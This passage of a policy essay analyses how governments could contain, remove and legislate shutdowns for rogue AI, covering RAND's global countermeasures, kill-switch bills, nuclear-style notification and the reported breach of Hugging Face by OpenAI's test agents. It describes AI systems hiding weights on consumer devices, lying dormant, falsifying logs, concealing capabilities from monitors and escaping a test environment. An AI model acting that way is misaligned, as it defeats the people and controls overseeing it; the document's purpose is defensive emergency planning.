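The framework's most important rule is that responders must remove the threat before they lift containment, because otherwise they return to the situation they started from. A contained system may still be running, or a copy may be dormant. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that has hidden its weights across many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when governments relax their restrictions. The alternative to removal is to maintain containment indefinitely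 or to replace the affected computers and networks, which would be extremely expensive. Recovery can begin while the system is contained, but it is easier after removal.

### Three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2025), considers possible responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers three extreme measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

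**High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics and send surges through power lines. In 1962 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, according to the news site 112.ua. Some streetlights failed in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away.

The main pulse reaches only places within the explosion's line of sight. From 400 km up, the horizon is about 2,200 km away, so one explosion covers a circle containing about 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole surface would take more than 34 explosions because the circles must overlap, though covering only land would take fewer. Even inside a circle, some computers would survive, particularly shielded ones. The pulses would also disable hospitals, water pumps and satellites, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack.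 This option hardly seems usable, especially as it would destroy much of the equipment needed to check whether it had worked.

**Global internet shutdown.** The internet consists of many separate networks that continually exchange messages about which addresses they can reach. Interfering with these messages could cut networks off from one another. In October 2021, Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes, which made its services unreachable for about six hours.

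Doing this to the whole internet is much harder, and may be practically impossible because it has so many cables and alternative routes. Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, although it would probably keep spreading somewhere. Copies on disconnected machines would also keep running. Payments, deliveries and much of the telephone system would stop working, and responders in different countries would struggle to talk to each other. Cutting off one region early, while most copies are inside it, seems considerably more useful than attempting a global shutdown late.

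**Specialised AI against the rogue system.** Vermeer considers two designs. "Digital vermin" would be self-modifying programs that colonise computers and compete with the rogue AI for processing power and storage, which might weaken or expose it. A "hunter/killer" would seek out and delete copies of the rogue AI. Either could in theory reach any machine the rogue AI could reach.

A hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so responders might create a second system they couldn't control. Both the hunter/killer and the vermin would also interfere with computers whose owners had not agreed to it. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* nevertheless ranks this option as causing the least collateral damage of the three, with the internet shutdown in the middle. Both designs are hypothetical, and Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher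 thinks such tools would be more useful for removal than for containment, since they can't immediately cut off what the rogue AI depends on.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer concluded that none of the three measures is a reliable solution. The analysis was preliminary, done on paper, and assumed that the AI was already everywhere. It is a good reason not to rely on a last-minute global measure, but it does not address how well responders could do by starting earlier and removing copies one at a time.

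### Growth against removal

If copies multiply at a daily rate *g* and responders remove them at a daily rate *r*, then *N*₀ copies become *N*₀e^((*g* − *r*)*t*) after *t* days. The population shrinks only if *r* is greater than *g*. If copies double every five days, which is in the range Zhou and Freeman suggest for household devices, *g* is ln 2 ÷ 5, or about 0.139 a day.

| Removal rate | What happens to 1,000 copies |
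|---|---|
| None | They double every 5 days |
| 10% a day | They still double, about every 18 days |
| 20% a day | They fall to one in about 113 days |
| 20% a day, with containment halving the growth rate | They fall to one in about 53 days |

Containment and removal work better together. In this example, blocking the route copies use to spread, such as by repairing the weakness they exploit, shortens the work by two months even if no one finds copies faster.

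A constant percentage is an optimistic assumption, because the workload grows with the population. Suppose instead that responders can clean 200 machines a day. With 1,000 copies, about 139 new ones appear each day, so the population slowly shrinks. Above about 1,440 copies, new ones appear faster than the responders can clean machines. A population of 1,000 reaches that point in less than three days if no one is cleaning machines, so a short delay in starting could decide the outcome. Growth would eventually slow as the copies ran out of suitable machines, but the population might be very large by then.

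The last copies will probably also be harder to find, because the first ones that responders catch will tend to be on busy, well-monitored machines whose owners cooperate. If the removal rate is 20% a day until 100 copies remain and then drops to 15%, getting from 1,000 copies to one takes about 443 days. If it drops to 10% instead, the population falls to about 100 in 38 days and then starts growing again.

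The decline can be misleading even before that. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 copies are on machines where responders find only 5% a day, and those 50 spread to similar machines. The total falls for 17 days, to about 560, and is back at 1,000 by day 32. The other group, which starts at 950, halves about every 11 days throughout. A team that mostly counted the copies that were easy to find would report good progress while the emergency was getting worse.

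Reducing the number of copies to one isn't enough either. If responders then stopped searching and lifted containment, the remaining copy could replicate until there were 1,000 again in about 50 days.

### Knowing that the emergency is over

The IAEA's *Arrangements for the Termination of a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2018), known as GSG-11, describes what officials should do before declaring an emergency over. They should have the source of radiation under control and expect no further significant release. They should understand where the contamination is, how it reaches people and how the situation is likely to develop. They should also assess the remaining doses, consult the people affected and prepare for events that might require new protective actions.

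GSG-11 allows a community to move from an emergency to long-term management before all the contamination is removed, once the remaining dose is around 20 millisieverts a year or less. That level still calls for monitoring and some restrictions. Partial removal is workable because contamination doesn't multiply, and whatever workers leave behind slowly decays. But if responders remove 90% of a population of copies that doubles every five days, the population returns to its original size in about 17 days.

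| Condition for ending a nuclear emergency | Closest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The source is under control | Responders have stopped every known copy and closed the route it used | Unknown copies may be using another route |
| Officials expect no further significant release | No remaining copy can restart or spread | Copies may be dormant, and published weights remain available |
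| Officials understand the situation | Records show which copy created which | The AI may have falsified or deleted records |
| Remaining doses are tolerable | Ordinary security can keep any remaining copies in check | For a highly capable system, one copy may be too many |

Records of which copy created which would be particularly useful. If a recovered log shows that one copy launched four others and responders have found only three, they know at least one is missing. Health officials trace the contacts of infectious patients for a similar reason.

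Disease control also offers a model for deciding how long to wait. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over if no new cases appear for 42 days, twice the longest expected incubation period, after the last patient has recovered or been buried. For an active AI copy, responders could base the waiting period on their chance of detecting it. If they had a 5% chance each day of noticing one remaining copy, they would need about 90 days without a detection before the chance of having missed it fell to 1%. But a copy can stay switched off indefinitely, with essentially no chance of showing up in network traffic, so no waiting period would rule it out. Responders would have to search storage as well as watch for activity, and they couldn't search every privately owned device in the world.

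This suggests using different standards for different systems. For a modest published model that someone had turned into a worm, governments could end the emergency once ordinary measures, such as software updates and virus scanning, removed copies faster than they spread and could keep doing so indefinitely. Some copies would survive, as copies of older worms have. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, still infected hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, long after defenders had mostly cut it off from the people controlling it. That standard would be far too weak for a system that could rebuild itself from one copy and do catastrophic harm.

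In the second case, responders could at least lift containment in stages. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Responders could reconnect one region or type of device at a time, monitor it for longer than they expected a copy to take to become active, and keep the ability to disconnect it again. This would catch a copy that resumed as soon as it had a connection, but a copy could avoid detection by staying inactive until the last restriction was lifted.

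## Who may order a shutdown and how governments would coordinate

A developer can stop its own copies of a model without permission. But it may not want to, and harsher measures, such as disconnecting a data centre that belongs to another company, may need a government order. An emergency plan must specify who can give that order, on what evidence, and who warns other countries. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law for this purpose, but the US government had forced a frontier model offline once, using export controls.

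### The export-control order of June 2026

A Commerce Department order against foreign users took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. The order came in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and the company complied within hours. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the national security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

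The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let officials impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

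It is unclear whether the rules reach that far. A model's weights are plainly a kind of technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expresses doubt that using a model counts as a "release" of it. Someone could train an imitation on the model's answers, but the rules don't treat ordinary software as released just because a determined user could extract its secrets.

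The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a bypass that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Such disagreements are probably unavoidable in an emergency, because the government and the company will interpret incomplete evidence differently, and someone has to decide before the dispute is resolved.

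Critics objected mainly to the choice of legal instrument. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, called export control the government's "fastest and least answerable instrument". The think tank CEPA complained that the order came without warning or a transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with the company, publicly celebrated the order.

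This does not prove that the order was political, but the procedure would not have stopped a political one, because officials did not have to publish their evidence, show that a narrower measure would fail, or set an end date. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer condition than repairing a bypass.

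Anthropic did not oppose the government having this power. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model found unacceptably risky in such testing, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

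### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order AI shutdowns, exercised through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. This definition probably leaves out a company that only publishes weights for download, and a new company could have a very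 capable model on the market for months before meeting the revenue test. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the coverage could change.

Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated restrictions like the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, including moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It must consider that these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

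Four kinds of event count as a covered incident, provided they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
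- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Three of the four can therefore apply before anybody is hurt, which makes them much better suited to emergencies than most of California's current definition. The list omits theft of model weights by people, although this may be the most common way for a model to leave its developer's control.

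CISA may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident once it has determined that the incident occurred and has consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, and it must report to Congress.

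The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey in the meantime. CISA then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is denied. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It makes sense not to pause the order automatically during an appeal, since a dangerous model could otherwise keep running throughout the litigation. But the request for reconsideration goes to the same officials who gave the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for an order.

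Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a long time. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

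The bill could undermine its requirement for a working switch by not counting a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but it could also excuse a company whose shutdown system failed when CISA ordered the company to use it. Regular tests would find most such defects earlier, but the bill does not explicitly require them.

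### What the bill omits

Compared with the nuclear rules, the bill is detailed about stopping a model and thin on almost everything else.

| Function | Nuclear emergency plan | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before operation | The regulator must find that protective measures can and will be taken | None |
| Roles | Duties for the operator and for state and local bodies | Duties for the company and CISA, but none for states, data centre landlords or the owners of affected systems |
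| Triggers | Measurable action levels, agreed with local governments | Four kinds of incident, one with a numerical threshold |
| Notification | Calls to authorities within minutes, then public alerts | A report to CISA within 15 days, and notice to users after an order |
| Protective action | Evacuation, sheltering and medical care | Restrictions on the model; no measures to protect the public |
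| Recovery | General plans for recovery and re-entry | CISA must consider backups and earlier versions; no procedure for lifting an order |
| Exercises | Periodic exercises, with correction of faults | None |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the bill's purpose is narrower and CISA could add detail in its rules. The bill would be a useful part of an emergency plan. But it includes no instructions for how hospitals and utilities should protect themselves if a shutdown order worked on every server the company ran while a copy of the AI kept running elsewhere.

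The bill's most awkward omission may be its exclusion of tests. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents in a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that this breach might not have been a covered incident, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that reaches another company's servers has left that environment, so the breach was arguably covered. A sentence ending the exemption once a system affects anything outside the test would remove the doubt.

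### Competing proposals

At the end of November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because House Democrats will set the chamber's agenda and have elected Lieu as their caucus chair.

The Senate has its own version, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance it by unanimous consent in September, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can stop a bill under that procedure, so the block is weak evidence of how the full Senate would vote.

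California is also pursuing a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September, citing agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. On 18 November he promoted a kill switch among a wider set of recommendations, as LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, a state order could affect users around the world.

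Two governments with shutdown powers could give the same company incompatible instructions. For example, California might order a model shut down while a federal agency orders it kept running to defend a power grid. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A later outline from one of its sponsors would let more protective state laws stand. Whichever approach Congress takes, an emergency plan would need a rule for which order prevails.

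### Who decides, what stops, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, Klaassen and Frazier argue that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

Leaving the shutdown decision to developers avoids political abuse but fails if a developer is unwilling or unable to act. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for shutdown powers, adds two cases in which even a willing developer may not be enough. A company that notices a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach someone who would act on it, or a regulator might have to stop several companies at once.

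Giving the power to a government creates the opposite danger, that an administration could use it to punish a company it disliked, or threaten to use it to win concessions on something else. The Kill Switch Act's protections against this are better than those of an export-control letter, but weaker than they look. The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence both answer to the same president as the Secretary of Homeland Security, so consulting them adds expertise but little independence. The report to Congress has no deadline. Judicial review is the one independent check, and it might come only after the company has lost weeks of business.

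A time limit on shutdown orders would help. American federal judges can issue an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. A shutdown order could similarly take effect immediately and expire after, say, three days unless a judge with a security clearance renewed it. The government could still act on thin evidence, but it could not keep a model off for long without showing that evidence to someone outside the administration.

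A time limit also reduces the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a model costs its users $50 million a day and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a real emergency. A one-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 0.5%, while an 18-day stop needs a chance above 9%. Officials could therefore reasonably order a short pause on evidence that would not justify a long one.

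What a shutdown order should stop depends on where the incident is happening. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes shutdowns at many levels, from a single chip or network address to a whole data centre. The organisation that controls the shutdown mechanism may be neither the model's developer nor its owner. Before giving an order, officials have to find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

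Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA could give orders only to covered companies. In Colgan and colleagues' example of an agent in a leased data centre, the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little to be covered, and the building's operator would not be covered either. CISA could order the developer to act, but the developer could not stop the copy in the data centre. A better law would let officials give limited orders to whoever controlled the relevant machines, and would compensate bystanders such as the data centre's other tenants.

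The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues against any mandatory switch. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The following year, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article argues that a mandatory AI switch would similarly create a vulnerability in systems that banks, power grids and water utilities increasingly depend on. Foreign governments might also avoid American AI if Washington could have it turned off.

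The first objection is strongest for switches built into chips or customers' equipment. Developers of hosted models already control their own servers, and the June order showed that Anthropic could withdraw two models within hours without any new mechanism. The bill would leave that control with the company instead of giving the government direct access. But a tested, well-documented stop control would attract attackers, so developers would need to protect it at least as carefully as the model weights.

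The worry about foreign customers is harder to answer, because the June order gave good reason for it. A law could require officials to spare foreign hospitals and utilities where possible, or to give their governments advance warning. The Kill Switch Act requires neither. Its notice to users would still be an improvement on June, when customers learned of the shutdown as it happened.

Loss of control is defined so broadly that it is difficult to say when an order is justified. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The proportionality requirement should prevent CISA from shutting down a model over that, but officials who want a shutdown could still use the definition as an excuse. CyberScoop's article also argues that CISA would have too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures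 of how dangerous an agent is. Agreeing on specific action levels before an emergency would make it harder for CISA to abuse the power and for companies to dispute an order.

The bill might not prevent another order like the one in June. The bypass would probably not have been a covered incident, because Amazon's researchers had found it and Anthropic knew of no harm from it. But the bill would leave export controls in place, so an administration that couldn't meet the new standard could send another letter under those controls. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown of a commercial model, or apply similar safeguards to the other powers.

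### Britain's refusal

Britain has considered a similar power, although most leading developers are outside its jurisdiction. The debate concerned a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced in November 2025. The bill suited a shutdown power because it already proposed to regulate large data centres and let ministers direct regulated companies on national security grounds. Members of the House of Lords then called for a "last-resort power" that the state could use in an AI emergency.

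Andy Burnham's government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. According to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026), the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) also reported the refusal and quoted the argument that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligences created in the United States.

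The government's case against the switch is strong if the switch is meant to protect Britain by itself. Many of the models that British hospitals and banks use run on foreign companies' servers, some of them abroad. Closing British data centres could stop essential services while leaving a dangerous system running in Virginia. Ministers might also come under pressure to use the power before anyone knew whether it would help, and the power could discourage companies from building data centres in Britain.

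Even if all of this is true, supporters of the power have a good argument. In some emergencies, a copy of the AI system would be in a British building, perhaps under an operator that refused to cooperate. If ministers had no clear authority, they would have to improvise or go to court while the copy spread. A power limited to identified machines, with a short time limit and quick judicial review, would do little harm if nobody used it.

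The Cabinet Office's remark is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a national switch than against having one. Parliament could reasonably reject a broad power to close the country's data centres but accept a narrow one to stop particular systems. The government would also need plans to keep services running if a foreign company or government withdrew a model, as happened in June, and a British kill switch would not help with that.

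### China's emergency system

China could add AI to its existing general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law, passed in 2007 and revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. The system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Officials classify most emergencies into four levels of severity, which determine which level of government is responsible, and issue warnings in blue, yellow, orange or red. In February 2025, a revised national emergency plan added AI security to the risks that authorities should monitor.

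*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, November 2025) notes that China had not yet developed concrete mechanisms for the first two phases, prevention and warning, and proposes borrowing them for frontier models from AI developers' safety frameworks. A developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities before deployment. If the model reached a threshold set in advance, the developer would have to apply stronger safeguards that it had already planned. Test results could also feed into the government's warning system, much as a rising river level triggers a flood warning.

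This arrangement is attractive because AI would not need its own emergency organisation. Provincial officials already know how to activate a response level, mobilise hospitals and restore services, and the system includes recovery from the start. The US bill gives CISA a power over developers but does not connect that power to the people who would have to deal with the consequences.

However, the proposal has the same limits as safety frameworks. A capability test before release gives early warning that a model could be dangerous, but it can't detect that a particular copy has escaped. The paper also argues only that the approaches are compatible, and doesn't show that combining them would work in practice.

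A centralised system also depends on officials reporting bad news to their superiors. The first cases of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but the World Health Organization did not receive an official report until February 2003. China built much of its present emergency system in response to that failure. Local officials may still hesitate to report an incident at an important AI company, especially if the province has invested in it. American companies have similar reasons not to report incidents, though these reasons are more often commercial than political.

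### Warning other governments

Chernobyl is the main precedent for international emergency notification. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident only that evening. Other countries lost time in which they could have kept children indoors and cattle off contaminated grass.

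Governments negotiated two treaties that summer and adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release has crossed, or may cross, an international border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The notice gives the nature, time and exact location of the accident. As information becomes available, the country must add details such as the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective measures it has taken or plans to take. Each member names an authority and a point of contact, and the agency keeps its own contact point open around the clock.

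The companion treaty on assistance lets a country ask others for experts, equipment or medical treatment. The countries it asks must promptly say whether they can help. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory, which makes foreign teams easier to accept.

Neither treaty has penalties, and the duty to notify depends partly on a country's own judgement. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to notify anyone even if an accident had occurred. The stations at least showed that something had happened, but AI has no comparable detection network. A country attacked by an escaped model might reasonably mistake the attacker for a foreign intelligence service.

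An AI convention would need a trigger that does not depend on distance or wind. Gomez and colleagues' automatic criteria could serve, particularly those met when dangerous weights are lost without confirmed containment or when a developer cannot confirm that it can stop a system. Since no one can predict which countries a copy will reach, the notice should go to every member. It would also have to go out within hours, which is impossible if the developer has 15 days to tell its own government, so countries would first have to shorten their domestic deadlines.

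An AI incident notice needs more care than a nuclear one because a full description of the incident could teach others how to repeat it, whereas the location of a damaged reactor is safe to publish. A first notice could contain what defenders need to block the system, such as the network addresses it uses, the accounts it has taken over, and digital fingerprints of its weight files. The fingerprints stop matching if the system alters its files even slightly, so members would have to keep updating them. Details of an unrepaired weakness could go first to the people able to fix it.

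Military systems would be the hardest subject to agree on. Under the 1986 notification convention, states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI, even though it could exclude some of the most dangerous systems. One compromise would let them warn others about a system's effects without identifying it.

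Existing AI agreements do much less. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires members to exchange information, where appropriate, about significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no emergency deadline and largely leaves out national security. The international network of government AI institutes, formed the same year, works mainly on testing methods. It was not designed as an emergency service, but it could supply experts who already know one another.

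The United States and China held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement set up a way to report an AI emergency. An urgent warning between Washington and Beijing would probably have to go through diplomatic, military or cybersecurity contacts created for other purposes.

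Those contacts may fail when relations are bad. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. An AI emergency could easily begin during similar tension, with each side suspecting the other of an attack. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 are a more promising model than a telephone line between leaders. Duty officers there exchange standard messages every day. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the link for cyber incidents as well.

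A warning is most useful if the recipient can act on it. Suppose an American developer traces a copy of its model to a data centre near London, and the US government asks Britain for help under an AI version of the assistance convention. British officials could pass the request on immediately, but if the operator refused, they would need legal authority to make it comply. American officials would face the same problem with a British request, because the Kill Switch Act would not let CISA give orders to an ordinary data centre landlord.

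## Exercises, real incidents and plans that work only on paper

People carrying out an emergency plan must do things they have rarely done before, often with strangers from other organisations. A plan can assign every task to the right person and still fail because a phone number is out of date or two agencies are counting on the same police officers. Nuclear regulators therefore make operators and local officials rehearse, and they grade the results.

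### How nuclear exercises work

The NRC's Appendix E requires every American nuclear plant to hold a full exercise of its emergency plan every two years. Plant staff respond to a simulated accident from the control room and emergency centres. State and county officials open their own emergency centres, decide whether to order an evacuation, and show how they would alert the public, direct traffic and check evacuees for contamination. Residents stay at home during the exercise. Operators hold smaller drills between full exercises. A new plant must hold an exercise with offsite participation in the two years before it receives its first full-power licence.

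NRC inspectors assess the operator, and FEMA evaluates the offsite responders. They check whether staff classified the emergency correctly, notified the authorities in time and recommended the right protective action. The operator must also critique its own performance and correct any weaknesses it finds. If FEMA finds a fault that casts doubt on whether officials could protect the public, the responsible agency normally has 120 days to show that it has fixed it. The NRC can order a repeat exercise if the first went so badly that inspectors can't tell whether the plan would work.

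By the 2000s the exercises had become predictable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) lists features that appeared in almost all of them. The emergency rose through the four classes in order, staff could never fix the fault before radiation escaped, and the release came after a general emergency was declared and stopped before the exercise ended. Operators designed these scenarios with state and local agencies so that graders could see every key function. The NRC worried that responders were learning to expect a sequence that a real accident would probably not follow.

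The 2011 rule requires operators to vary the scenario over an eight-year cycle. At least one exercise must involve an attack on the plant, one must have little or no release, and one must start at or jump quickly to one of the two highest emergency classes. Attacks create problems that accidents don't. Police officers who are supposed to direct evacuation traffic may have to defend the plant, staff may be unable to reach their usual emergency centre, and the normal assembly points could be dangerous. However, county officials get less practice in an exercise where no radiation escapes.

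Regular exercises don't guarantee a good response. Between 2000 and 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 13 real events in which an operator declared an emergency too late or not at all, although all the operators were subject to the exercise rules. During a fire in April 1991, staff at one plant were so busy that they failed to notify some key responders. Participants in a scheduled exercise know the date in advance and have usually cleared their other work.

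### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Governments have begun to rehearse AI incidents too. In June 2024, CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with companies. A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion of an invented emergency, without operating real equipment. CISA used that exercise and a second one to write a voluntary playbook for sharing information, published in January 2025.

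*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes a tabletop exercise about loss of control. The researchers ran their "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

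In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through computers worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

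The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined its chance of responding correctly a week later.

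Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But every group questioned whether the government could shut down so many systems. To decide which to disconnect first, they fell back on the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was not detailed enough.

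In the second turn, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players would have asked civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

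A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find missing information, authority and contacts. For example, an official may ask for a list of systems to disconnect and learn that none exists. The exercise can't show whether disconnecting those systems would work, how long it would take or whether their owners would agree. Between turns, Smith and colleagues also told the players who the attacker was, which removed the hardest problem. Nobody played the AI as an opponent that could adapt to the players' decisions. Fifty people in four slightly different sessions are too few to predict what a real committee would do.

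### What happened at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 11 and 13 July 2026 tested the part of the exercise that RAND's facilitators had supplied. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected and contained an intrusion by autonomous AI agents and reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know which model had powered the agents.

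OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they sent these to Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

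OpenAI took nine days from the first compromise to work out that its own agents were responsible. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes this as one of the main findings of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source by comparing evidence, which either company could have refused to share. If the victim had been a power company during a tense period with China, officials could have spent those nine days in the situation described in the first turn of RAND's scenario.

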